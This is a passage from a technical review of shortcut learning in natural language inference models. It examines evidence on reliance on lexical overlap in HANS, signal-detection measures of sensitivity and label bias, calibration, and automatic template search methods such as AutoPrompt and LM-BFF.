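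Kavumba and colleagues then shuffled the words within each HANS sentence and tested the same models again. The MNLI model still labeled about 91% of the pairs "entailment", whichever label was correct, and Kavumba and colleagues conclude that this model hardly uses meaning. The SNLI results are less clear-cut because shuffling lowered accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs from 57.0% to 16.7%, so that model must have been using word order to reject many of the original pairs.

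### Two experiments on COPA

COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) tests commonsense reasoning. Each question gives a premise and asks which of two alternatives is its more plausible cause or effect. For the premise "I tipped the bottle," the alternatives are that the liquid in the bottle froze or that it poured out.

To find questions with context cues, Kavumba and colleagues shuffled the words in the answer choices. RoBERTa still picked the right answer 78% of the time. They classified a question as having a cue if most of their models solved it despite the shuffling. They then finetuned RoBERTa-large with prompts on 8 to 100 ordinary COPA examples. It scored between 82% and 88% on the questions with a context cue and between 53% and 58% on the rest, where guessing gives 50%. The difference was already 27 points with eight training examples.

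The test for contextless cues used an existing division of COPA, based on which questions RoBERTa could answer from the choices alone. This time, small training sets produced no meaningful gap. With 16 examples, the prompted model scored 77.0% on questions with a cue and 77.4% on questions without one. The gap stayed below 2 points up to 32 examples and reached 4.6 points at 100. The model therefore did not rely on contextless cues until it had more data, as expected if it must learn them from the training set.

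The context result is weaker evidence for a shortcut. Shuffling removes word order but leaves the words, and "poured" fits a tipped bottle better than "froze" in any order. A model that uses this association draws on the kind of knowledge COPA tests. A model can't solve the remaining questions from the words alone, so they may simply be harder.

### The hypothesis-only score on MNLI

Kavumba and colleagues also looked for contextless cues in NLI by training RoBERTa with a classifier head on hypotheses alone. They report 90.1% accuracy on MNLI and 71.9% on SNLI, and conclude that the datasets contain more cues than previously known. Gururangan and colleagues had reached 53.9% and 67.0% with fastText, a much simpler classifier.

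A stronger model should find more cues, but Bowman and colleagues ran the same test with RoBERTa and got far lower scores on MNLI. So did Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial NLI*, who trained on SNLI and MNLI together.

| Source | Model | Input | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText | Hypothesis | 53.9% | 67.0% |
| Bowman and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | Hypothesis | 62.0% | – |
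| Nie and colleagues | RoBERTa | Hypothesis | 62.0% | 71.8% |
| Kavumba and colleagues | RoBERTa | Hypothesis | 90.1% | 71.9% |
| Bowman and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | Both sentences | 90.4% | – |
| Nie and colleagues | RoBERTa | Both sentences | 90.8% | 92.6% |

The SNLI figures agree almost exactly, but the MNLI figure is 28 points too high and matches RoBERTa's score when it reads both sentences. The most likely explanation is a mistake that let the MNLI model read the premises. People wrote the hypotheses in MNLI, and nobody else has found that many cues in them. Hypothesis-only scores near 90% do occur on data written by language models, which leave their own cues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT model trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 88% on examples written by GPT-4. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*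 (2025) found that the capitalized word "There" indicates entailed hypotheses in such data.

The error matters because Kavumba and colleagues used this classifier to divide the test set. They labeled an example "with cues" if most of their hypothesis-only models got it right. Their prompted model scored 69.5% on those examples, 38.6% on the others and 66.7% overall, so about 91% of the test set counted as having cues. If the classifier was actually given both sentences, the remaining 9% are just the examples that a fully trained RoBERTa gets wrong.

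Many of those examples are hard for any model, and some have doubtful labels. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, and every run misclassified the same 526 of 9,815 validation examples, some of which were arguably mislabeled. A model finetuned on 48 pairs would do badly on such examples whether or not it used cues, so the 30.9-point gap on MNLI is not evidence about contextless cues.

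The SNLI split does not have this problem. The prompted model scored 82.2% on its examples with cues and 67.1% on the rest, a gap of 15.1 points. Part of this gap could still come from differences in difficulty, since Gururangan and colleagues warn that the examples a hypothesis-only classifier solves also contain genuine inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. They also found that even the most revealing words are not very frequent, so a model can learn only a few of them from 16 examples per label.

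### Whether the shortcut precedes finetuning

The error does not affect the HANS results. Under both this view and the forgetting view, those results show that a prompted RoBERTa-large relies heavily on overlap after it is finetuned on MNLI. The views differ on whether the model was robust before finetuning. Utama and colleagues say it was, based on its zero-shot scores. Kavumba and colleagues tested only finetuned models, so their results cannot directly settle the question.

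By the counts in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, about three in four random samples of 48 MNLI pairs would contain no entailed pair with complete overlap. Yet after training on 48 pairs, the model accepted almost every overlapping pair in HANS. It may have learned the rule from partial overlap, since entailed hypotheses in the MNLI sample of Bowman and colleagues have on average 4.5 words that are not in the premise, compared with 5.8 for contradictions and 7.2 for neutral hypotheses. But these differences would be hard to learn from 16 examples of each label. It seems more likely that the pretrained model already tended to treat overlap as agreement, and that a little finetuning brought this out.

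Evidence from a much larger model also counts against the idea that models are robust before finetuning. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that this 530-billion-parameter model scored only slightly above chance on HANS when tested zero-shot, and that its inherent biases drove its answers. It did much better with worked examples in the prompt, so the low score does not show that it lacked the necessary grammatical knowledge.

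Another test is to freeze the pretrained weights during training. *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) did this by training only adapters, small modules inserted into each layer of the model. RoBERTa-large scored 75.9% on HANS with adapters and 80.0% with ordinary finetuning, while RoBERTa-base scored 57.2% with adapters and 73.1% with ordinary finetuning. Each adapter result comes from a single run, but neither suggests that freezing the weights prevents the shortcut.

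### Model size and longer training

The main reply to Kavumba and colleagues is that reliance on overlap is a weakness of small or briefly trained models. Bandel and colleagues finetuned several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and the similar model ELECTRA on full training sets. They trained each model six times with different seeds and learning rates and took the median. Each cell below gives the result after one pass through MNLI, then after six. The HANS columns cover only the lexical overlap part of that dataset.

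| Model | MNLI | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments | Heuristic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.8 → 84.5 | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 | 93.7 → 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 84.9 → 85.8 | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 | 63.5 → 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 | 89.7 → 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 → 89.3 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 | 18.4 → 4.2 |

Unlike BERT-base, the other three models got much better at telling the two classes apart. MNLI accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points, so the standard test barely reflects the change.

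Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from rare examples, and that this ability comes from pretraining. To check, they measured the pretrained models' perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on 3,000 unseen sentences. The large models' perplexity was 4% to 8% lower than the base models' on probable sentences and 15% to 33% lower on improbable ones. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the same ability improves the HANS scores.

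The improvement is smaller on other tests. After six training passes through Quora Question Pairs, the best model, ELECTRA-large, still had a gap of 51.7 points on PAWS. On 365 reading questions that share most of their words with the passage, the larger ELECTRA had about half the gap of the smaller one, but extra training made almost no difference. Bhargava and colleagues, who tested on all of HANS, got only 80% to 82% from RoBERTa-large. Their BERT models with 4 million to 42 million parameters all stayed near 50%, showing no benefit from size in that range. ALBERT models with fewer than 20 million parameters reached 67% to 71%, so parameter count isn't the whole explanation.

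A good HANS score also doesn't mean that a model has stopped preferring overlap. Bhargava and colleagues took MNLI training examples on which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had low confidence and corrupted the spelling of some words. This should have made overlap harder to detect, but accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on entailments and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradictions. When their confidence was low, the models seem to have relied on the remaining overlap.

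These results have a more basic limit as a reply to Kavumba and colleagues. Both groups used RoBERTa-large, yet it scored 92.4% on the lexical overlap non-entailments in Bandel and colleagues' experiment and 9.3% in Kavumba and colleagues'. Model size cannot explain that difference, but the training data probably can, since Bandel and colleagues used all of MNLI and Kavumba and colleagues used a sample of 48 pairs. Bhargava and colleagues cite earlier research showing that longer finetuning does not help without the few HANS-like examples in MNLI, and a sample of 48 pairs will almost never include one.

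### Variation between identical training runs

Chance also affects comparisons on HANS. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 BERT models from the same pretrained weights on the same MNLI data for three epochs, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments in HANS ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points.

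Accuracy varied even more on individual sentence types. On pairs that swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. The zero in the original HANS experiment was thus unusually bad, and some runs learned to use the distinction between subject and object without any added data. On passives, however, no run got more than 4% right.

The finding that such models use the shortcut holds despite this variation. Every run scored at least 93% on the lexical overlap entailments, so even the run that did best on the non-entailments scored at least about 38 points lower on them. But the variation makes small differences between methods hard to interpret. The lexical overlap non-entailments are a sixth of HANS, so moving from 5% to 55% on them changes the overall score by about 8 points. The 2.2-point advantage of prompt-based over classifier-head finetuning in the experiments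 by Utama and colleagues could easily be due to chance, even though they took the median of five runs.

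## The view that prompt and scoring format create part of the measured reliance

A model's scores on HANS depend both on how well it distinguishes entailments from non-entailments and on which answer it favors. According to the third view of the overlap heuristic, some of the reliance that researchers measure is a preference for one answer. Both the prompt and the rule that turns the model's output into a label can make a "Yes" answer more likely. Accuracy then rises on the entailments and falls on the non-entailments, which widens the heuristic gap even though the model distinguishes the two classes as well as before.

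### Sensitivity and label bias

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, measures the two things separately. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well a model separates two classes. For HANS it is

$$d' = z(\text{accuracy on entailments}) - z(1 - \text{accuracy on non-entailments})$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. The second term uses the share of non-entailments that the model wrongly accepts. If the model accepts both classes equally often, *d′* is zero. The matching measure of label bias is the criterion, *c*:

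$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{accuracy on entailments}) + z(1 - \text{accuracy on non-entailments})\right]$$

A negative *c* means that the model leans toward "entailment," and a positive *c* means that it leans the other way.

Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of entailments and 40% of non-entailments under one prompt, so it mislabels 60% of non-entailments as entailments. Since *z*(0.90) is 1.28 and *z*(0.60) is 0.25, its sensitivity *d′* is 1.03 and its response bias *c* is −0.77. Under a second prompt it scores 70% and 69%, which gives a *d′* of 1.02 and a *c* of −0.01. The accuracy gap between the classes has fallen from 50 points to 1, but the model is no better at telling them apart.

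The same calculation applies to the lexical overlap results of Bandel et al. and Kavumba et al. The figures are approximate because they come from medians or averages over several training runs.

| Model and training | Entailments | Non-entailments | Gap | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, one pass through MNLI | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 | 0.13 | −1.86 |
| BERT-base, six passes | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 | 0.14 | −0.23 |
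| RoBERTa-base, one pass through MNLI | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 | 1.21 | −1.91 |
| RoBERTa-base, six passes | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 | 2.79 | −0.66 |
| RoBERTa-large, 48 MNLI pairs | 99.0% | 9.3% | 89.7 | 1.00 | −1.82 |
| RoBERTa-large, 48 SNLI pairs | 87.8% | 57.0% | 30.8 | 1.34 | −0.49 |

BERT-base and RoBERTa-base ended with similar gaps, but sensitivity more than doubled in RoBERTa-base and hardly changed in BERT-base. The two RoBERTa-large models differ mostly in bias. With its own *d′* of 1.00 and the SNLI model's criterion, the MNLI model would have a gap of about 34 points.

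A drop in accuracy after finetuning doesn't by itself show whether the model lost any ability to tell the classes apart, so it isn't enough to establish that finetuning erases knowledge. In experiments by Utama and colleagues, finetuning lowered RoBERTa-large's overall HANS accuracy from 62.6% to 54.8%. If the zero-shot model did equally well on entailments and non-entailments, its sensitivity (*d′*) was 0.64. If the finetuned model scored 99% on entailments and 10.6% on non-entailments, which average to 54.8%, its *d′* was 1.08, and sensitivity rose while accuracy fell. But if it scored 95% on entailments with the same overall accuracy, its *d′* was 0.59, slightly below the zero-shot value.

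That example also shows that *d′* is very unstable when a model gets almost every entailment right. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, where every model's hit rate is near 100%. The hit-rate term is then practically constant, so *d′* and *c* both vary only with the false alarm rate and cannot separate sensitivity from bias. Many finetuned models are in this position on HANS.

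Label bias can also make a remedy look better than it is. Ravuru and Srivastava tested LEACE, a method that removes information about a chosen concept from a model's internal representations. It scored well on the HANS non-entailments, but accuracy on the entailments fell to 72% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa. Every other method they tested kept accuracy on the entailments above 97%.

### What the criterion can hide

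A strongly negative *c* on HANS could reflect either a bias toward answering "Yes" or reliance on word overlap. Every HANS pair has high overlap, so neither *c* nor the heuristic gap can separate the two. Separating them requires other pairs or other prompts, for instance checking whether the model also favors "entailment" on pairs that share few words.

A model may also represent information that *d′* does not capture, because *d′* measures only how well the model's answers separate the classes. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations identified the right answer almost perfectly for every model, but several pretrained models did not use this information in their answers.

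### How far prompts move bias and sensitivity

The third view predicts that changing the prompt will mostly change *c*. The clearest tests come from tasks other than NLI. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models a fixed set of safe and unsafe requests and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. Average *c* was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was higher with the latter in all 13 models. Average *d′* varied only between about 2.25 and 2.46 across the types of prompt for which they found reliable differences.

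More detailed instructions had a similar effect. As prompts went from vague to explicit, and then to explicit with a rule for uncertain cases, *c* fell from 0.51 to 0.36, so the models refused more, while *d′* stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The models included the recent GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each of these on only 28 to 30 requests.

Laubrock also asked six pretrained models and their chat versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Swapping the two options in the question moved *c* by 0.78 on average and *d′* by 0.16. One model called 89% of short chat messages "AI" with one order and none with the other. Telling the models that 80% rather than 20% of the texts came from an AI moved *c* by 1.19 on average and *d′* by 0.14.

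The changes in sensitivity were small but not negligible. In Laubrock's comparisons, moving the question in front of the text changed the measured effect of chat training on *d′* by 0.30 on average, compared with an average effect size of 0.43. Prompt wording can alter what a model's answers distinguish, so a strict version of the third view, in which prompts affect only bias, is wrong.

There is direct evidence of label bias in NLI, and the direction of the bias depends on the format. *RBCorr* (2026) reports that current open models given a few worked examples lean moderately toward "No" on yes-no questions. On NLI datasets with numbered options, they lean strongly toward option 1. Llama 3.1 8B never chose option 2. If option 1 stands for entailment, this preference widens the heuristic gap, whereas a preference for "No" narrows it. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones, which have extra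 training in following requests, usually spread their answers more evenly.

### From label probabilities to an answer

Label words can also affect the measurement, because a model may assign "Yes" a higher probability than "No" regardless of the sentences. Models treat an answer word with a leading space as a different unit from the same word without one, so Laubrock added the probabilities of both forms. He also excluded from his statistical comparisons any condition in which the two answers together received less than 30% of the probability, since a model that puts most of its probability on other words is barely answering the question.

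Researchers can also vary the label words to see which part of a bias comes from the words themselves. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares thirteen pairs of labels, including French and German equivalents of "yes" and "no," and separates a preference for a word from a preference for a position or a verdict.

On HANS, converting three labels to two adds another bias. "Yes" can win with a probability just over one third if the evaluator takes the most likely word, but it needs more than half if the evaluator adds the probabilities of "Maybe" and "No". Adding can therefore change some predictions from entailment to non-entailment, but never the reverse. It can only raise accuracy on the non-entailments and lower it on the entailments, so it cannot widen the heuristic gap.

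The effect is largest when the model's probabilities are close to even. A model that gives each word a third of the probability would answer "non-entailment" to every pair under the adding rule and have a gap of −100 points. Utama and colleagues used this rule, which may have made their zero-shot model look more resistant to overlap than it was. The rule cannot explain the whole result, because a bias toward "non-entailment" alone would have left the overall score at 50%.

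Calibration tries to remove label bias after the fact. The evaluator puts an input without content, such as "N/A," into the template and records the label probabilities. These serve as an estimate of the model's preferences, and the evaluator divides them out:

$$\tilde{p}(y \mid x) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_0)}$$

Here *x* is the real input and *x*<sub>0</sub> is the empty one. For example, a model might give "Yes" 0.40, "Maybe" 0.35 and "No" 0.25 on the pair about the managers and the scientist, and 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 on the empty input. Dividing the first set by the second and rescaling to sum to 1 gives about 0.25, 0.36 and 0.39, which changes the answer from entailment to contradiction.

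With only two label words, this correction shifts the log-odds of "Yes" by the same amount for every input. The model's ranking of the pairs stays the same, so calibration changes the criterion but not the underlying sensitivity. In NLI, however, filling both slots with "N/A" makes the premise and hypothesis identical, so "Yes" is a reasonable answer. Dividing by the probability of "Yes" on this input could remove part of the overlap effect that the test is meant to measure.

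Calibration can also make results much worse. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested it on eight classification datasets, some with dozens of labels. Without worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 score of 30.6. Calibration reduced this to 5.7, while a version that normalizes for label length raised it to 46.7. The risk is probably smaller with "Yes," "Maybe" and "No," which are all single words.

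### The HANS analysis of Megatron-Turing

An early study of these effects on HANS examined Megatron-Turing NLG, the 530-billion-parameter model that scored only slightly above chance zero-shot. Its developers found that without worked examples, the model put on average 70% of its probability on the two answer words, "True" and "False." With two examples, this rose to 100%, and the examples also reduced a strong initial preference for one of the two classes.

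The mix of labels among the examples also affected the model's answers. Accuracy with two examples was 70.2%, and it rose to 73% when both were entailments. More entailment examples made the model less likely to answer "non-entailment," so it had apparently been giving that answer too often with mixed examples. Using more examples and moving the decision threshold raised accuracy to 78.6%.

The developers also reported accuracy for each of the 30 sentence patterns, using 32 examples and a correction for class preferences. The figures below are averages over the five patterns in each half of each group.

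| Heuristic | Entailments | Non-entailments | Gap | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 63.8% | 97.5% | −33.7 | 2.32 | 0.81 |
| Subsequence | 84.0% | 60.9% | 23.1 | 1.27 | −0.36 |
| Constituent | 76.1% | 70.3% | 5.9 | 1.24 | −0.09 |

The model rejected 97.5% of the pairs with a swapped subject and object, which the original BERT model had always accepted. It now rejected too many entailments in the lexical overlap group, accepting only 46% of those with a conjunction. But it still accepted too many hypotheses that were unbroken stretches of the premise. A fixed preference for "True" or "False" would shift its answers in the same direction in all three groups. Unless the correction treated the groups differently, the contrast suggests that the type of overlap influenced the model's answers. The developers likewise concluded that the model had strong class preferences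 and relied partly on the heuristics.

Their results show that worked examples can teach a model about particular sentence patterns as well as correct its bias. When the examples shared the test pair's sentence patterns, adding more of them improved accuracy substantially. When the developers excluded those patterns, only the largest and most thoroughly trained models gained from more than a few examples.

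### Scoring free-text answers

If a model writes its answer in words, the evaluator may misread it. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to prompt wording comes from such misreadings. They tested seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered questions from six benchmarks under 12 templates that differed in wording and answer format.

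The researchers then scored the results in two ways. The conventional method compared the probabilities of the multiple-choice options or used fixed rules to extract an answer from the text. In the second method, Gemini 2.0 Flash read each written answer and judged whether it matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the conventional method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the second method, the standard deviation was half a point.

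Model rankings also became more consistent. The table gives the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Scoring by a judge model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Conventional scoring was not always at fault. On MATH, where the rules recognize equivalent mathematical expressions, the correlation across all seven models was already 0.96, and using the judge hardly changed it. The judge was fairly reliable, since its verdicts closely agreed with the majority verdicts of three people who checked 3,600 answers.

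The human check also shows that some sensitivity to wording is real. The model was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on only 73% of the questions, and on 52% for GPQA Diamond. On the other questions, whether the model was right depended on the template. Average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change, because the gains and losses cancel out.

For the overlap heuristic, the study's findings apply mainly to scores from label probabilities and strict matching. None of its benchmarks is an NLI dataset. A judge can prevent scoring errors by counting "That doesn't follow" as a "No," but it cannot correct label bias, such as a model's tendency to write "Yes" too readily.

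Strict matching can reject many correct answers. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) reports a human check of 1,200 scored answers to factual questions, which found that automatic matching had rejected 30.1% of the correct ones, often because they were long or used a name missing from the answer key. Model judges can be inconsistent, however. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judge models two versions of the same instructions for comparing answers, and the preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 cases. The rate is probably lower for HANS, because deciding whether a reply means "yes" is easier than deciding which answer is better.

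### Separating label bias from reliance on overlap

A reader might object that the cause of a biased answer makes no difference to users. Someone who asks whether the scientist resigned and wrongly reads "yes" is misled whether the model followed the shared words or just tends to agree. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example from a test of when a model should call a software tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 65% and 64%, and about the same *d′*. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, and Phi often called it when it should not have. A user would notice that difference at once.

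The objection is right about the harm and is a good reason to keep reporting both accuracies, but the cause still matters for predicting and fixing the error. A preference for "Yes" may disappear when a user rephrases the question, and moving a threshold can correct it. Reliance on overlap should persist across phrasings, and no threshold can correct the cases where the model ranks a false hypothesis above a true one.

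Reversing the question separates a preference for a word from a judgment about the sentences. For HANS, one could ask, "Could the managers near the scientist have resigned without the scientist resigning?", where "No" means entailment. A preference for "Yes" now makes the model less likely to choose entailment, while reliance on overlap still makes it more likely to. If *c* is −0.8 with the ordinary question and −0.2 with the reversed one, the leaning toward entailment accounts for −0.5 of the ordinary score and the preference for "Yes" accounts for −0.3. Dong and colleagues used this method on 16 models that seemed reluctant to use tools. In four of them, the reluctance was mostly a preference for the word "No." The other twelve stayed reluctant after the correction.

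Testing whether the leaning toward entailment comes from overlap requires running the same prompt on pairs that share few words. If *c* is also −0.5 on those pairs, the model accepts hypotheses too easily in general. If it is close to zero, overlap is the likely cause. Accuracy on HANS alone cannot provide this comparison, and neither can scores from newer collections such as Shortcut Suite unless they include suitable controls.

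Researchers can also measure sensitivity without a threshold when label probabilities are available. Laubrock computed it from the area under the ROC curve. For entailment judgments, this area would be the chance that a random entailment receives higher odds of "Yes" than a random non-entailment. The method works even if the model gives every pair the same answer. It also avoids the usual *d′* formula's assumption that the model's evidence varies equally within both classes. Cacioli found unequal variation in all three models he tested. If the inequality were within the range he measured, changing only the threshold so that false acceptances fell from 60% to 31% could change *d′* by about 0.3.

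Matched questions give a more direct test. Dong and colleagues showed models the same tool in two situations, one that called for it and one where it would do harm. A model that ignores the situation assigns "Yes" about the same odds in both, whereas one that is merely too willing to act may answer "Yes" both times but with higher odds where the tool helps. For HANS, the equivalent is to pair the hypothesis "The doctors visited the lawyer" with the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer yesterday" and then with "The lawyer visited the doctors yesterday." Removing the deciding fact from the premise would also show whether the answer depended on it.

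## Whether handwritten and automatically searched templates differ

A person who writes a template usually tries to describe the task, whereas an automatic search keeps whichever template scores best on labeled examples. If the overlap heuristic scores well on those examples, the search could pick a template that encourages it, and the prompted model would then use the shortcut even though its weights had not changed. Utama and colleagues compared handwritten and searched templates on HANS and found almost no difference, but their comparison was small.

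### AutoPrompt

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, wanted to find out what pretrained models know without finetuning them. Their template for NLI consists of the premise, a blank, a few "trigger" tokens and the hypothesis. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the same triggers serve for every sentence pair. RoBERTa has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so five triggers allow roughly 3 × 10²³ combinations, far too many to try. AutoPrompt narrows them down as follows:

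1. It fills every trigger slot with a placeholder.
2. It runs the model on a batch of labeled pairs and computes how the log-probability of the correct labels would change if the embedding in one slot changed slightly. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model.
3. It uses this gradient to estimate the effect of putting each vocabulary token in the slot, and keeps the 10 or 50 most promising candidates.
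4. It tries each candidate on a second batch and keeps the one that makes the correct labels most probable.
5. It repeats the process, checks each new prompt on held-out labeled data and returns the best one it has found.

The estimate in step 3 treats the log-probability as a straight line near the current prompt. If **e**<sub>j</sub> is the embedding now in the slot and **e**<sub>w</sub> is the embedding of a candidate *w*, the expected gain is

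$$\Delta \log p(y \mid x) \approx (\mathbf{e}_w-\mathbf{e}_j)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_j}\log p(y \mid x)$$

The part involving **e**<sub>j</sub> is the same for every candidate, so the algorithm can rank the whole vocabulary with one dot product per token. The straight-line estimate is crude when one word replaces another, so step 4 tests the candidates properly.

AutoPrompt also searches for label words. It trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's vector at the blank, which gives a set of weights for each label. For each label, it then picks the vocabulary tokens whose output vectors best match those weights. Each label gets several tokens, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

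The results are hard to read. With triggers that Shin and colleagues found for NLI, the pair about the managers and the scientist would become:

> The managers near the scientist resigned ____ concretepathic workplace the scientist resigned.

The label words for contradiction include "nobody" and "nor," while those for entailment include "Agency" and the word fragment "ways." Even so, RoBERTa reached 69.3% accuracy with a searched prompt on a version of the NLI dataset SICK-E with three equally common labels, where guessing gives 33.3%. Its precision was highest for contradiction, at 84.9%, compared with 65.1% for entailment and 57.3% for neutral. Shin and colleagues suggest that the search works better for labels that natural words can express. Another possibility is that negative label words help the model respond to negation in the hypothesis, which is a surface cue.

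AutoPrompt has a known weakness that matters for measuring shortcuts. When one label was much more common than the others in the training data, the search often improved its results just by making that label more likely for every input. In preliminary tests on Quora Question Pairs and the NLI dataset RTE, neither handwritten prompts nor AutoPrompt did much better than chance.

### LM-BFF

Gao and colleagues' method, LM-BFF, produces more natural templates because a language model, T5, writes them. T5 learned in pretraining to fill gaps of any length in a text. For an entailed pair, LM-BFF gives T5 the premise, a gap, the word "Yes," another gap and the hypothesis. Whatever T5 writes in the gaps is a possible template.

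Text that suits one pair might not suit others, so the method looks for a template *t* that T5 finds probable across all the training examples *D* at once:

$$\max_t \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_{\text{T5}}\big(t \mid x, M(y)\big)$$

As before, *M(y)* is the label word for *y*. The search builds templates token by token and keeps the best 100 or so partial templates at each step. Gao and colleagues then finetuned RoBERTa-large separately with each finished template, on 16 examples per label, and ranked the templates by accuracy on a development set of the same size.

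T5 generates fluent text, but the automatic searches still produced some odd results. The top template for SNLI puts "no" straight after the blank, so an entailed pair reads "Yes, no," before the hypothesis. A separate search for label words once chose "Hi" to stand for entailment. Gao and colleagues warn that trying every assignment of label words would tend to uncover spurious correlations, because there are so few examples to check against. They therefore limited the search to words that the pretrained model already gave a high probability at the blank.

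Searched templates did about as well as handwritten ones on ordinary tests. After finetuning, both reached 68.3% on MNLI, and on SNLI the searched template scored 77.1% and the handwritten one 77.2%. On RTE, template search raised accuracy from 69.1% to 73.9%. Searching for label words instead of templates lowered the SNLI score to 75.6%.

### Optimizers that rewrite the prompt

Later methods do not use gradients and are meant to produce prompts that people can read and edit. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with Prompt Distillation* (2025) describes this shift and notes that many of these methods use a language model to guide the search. Typically, the model reads the current prompt, often with some examples that the target model answered incorrectly, and writes several revisions. A program scores each revision on labeled examples, and the best ones go into the next round. The optimizer needs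 only the target model's answers, so it also works on models whose weights are not public.

Readable prompts make one kind of shortcut easier to catch. An optimizer that works on MNLI could add the rule "Answer yes if the premise contains every word of the hypothesis." The scoring step would not remove this rule, but a person could notice it and delete it. Nobody could tell from an unreadable prompt such as "concretepathic workplace" what the model does with word overlap.

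### Why a search would not reject the shortcut

All of these methods choose a template by its results on labeled examples, so whether they penalize the overlap heuristic depends on how often it fails on those examples. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, the heuristic gives the wrong label for only 261 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs. A random development set of 48 pairs, the size LM-BFF uses for three labels, has about a 3% chance of containing any of them, so the search usually has no example of complete overlap on which the heuristic fails.

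A much larger development set would not solve the problem. Two templates could differ only on the 2,419 MNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain only words from the premise. With one, the model always answers "entailment" on these pairs. With the other, it uses word order and is right 80% of the time, whichever label is correct. The shortcut template gets 2,158 of the pairs right and the word-order template about 1,935, so a search over the whole dataset would select the shortcut template. On HANS, the word-order template would score 80% and the shortcut template 50%.

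But the preference would be very weak. The difference of 223 pairs is less than 0.06 percentage points of MNLI accuracy, while a single pair in a development set of 48 changes accuracy by about 2 points. Unless partial overlap also favors one of the templates, the choice between them would come down to chance. A search on ordinary data therefore gives a template that exploits overlap little advantage and no penalty.

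As long as the weights stay fixed, a template can only bring out tendencies the model already has. If pretraining gave the model a tendency to treat overlap as agreement, some templates may strengthen it. Finetuning can change the model much more, and LM-BFF ranks its templates only after finetuning.

The remedy would be to add counterexamples to the development set and rank templates by their accuracy on either the counterexamples or the examples that fit the shortcut, whichever is lower. Selection can make a difference, as it did for some smaller models when Mosbach and colleagues used HANS to decide when to stop training. However, this method requires knowing the shortcut in advance, and the test set must then contain different sentence patterns from the development set.

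### The direct comparison on HANS

Utama and colleagues took the three best MNLI templates that Gao and colleagues had found by search and used them in place of the handwritten one. Two of them put a form of "you are right" after the blank. The third is shorter:

> The managers near the scientist resigned. ____! The scientist resigned.

Its label words are "Meaning" for entailment, "Plus" for neutral and "Otherwise" for contradiction. These answers are unusual but not arbitrary, since "meaning" can introduce a consequence and "plus" can introduce an additional fact.

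The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy without training on the task and after prompt-based finetuning on 512 MNLI examples per label. Utama and colleagues do not state which row belongs to which searched template.

| Template | MNLI, zero-shot | MNLI, finetuned | HANS, zero-shot | HANS, finetuned | Change on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 51.1% | 84.3% | 62.6% | 54.8% | −7.8 |
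| Searched 1 | 46.3% | 84.2% | 62.0% | 53.2% | −8.8 |
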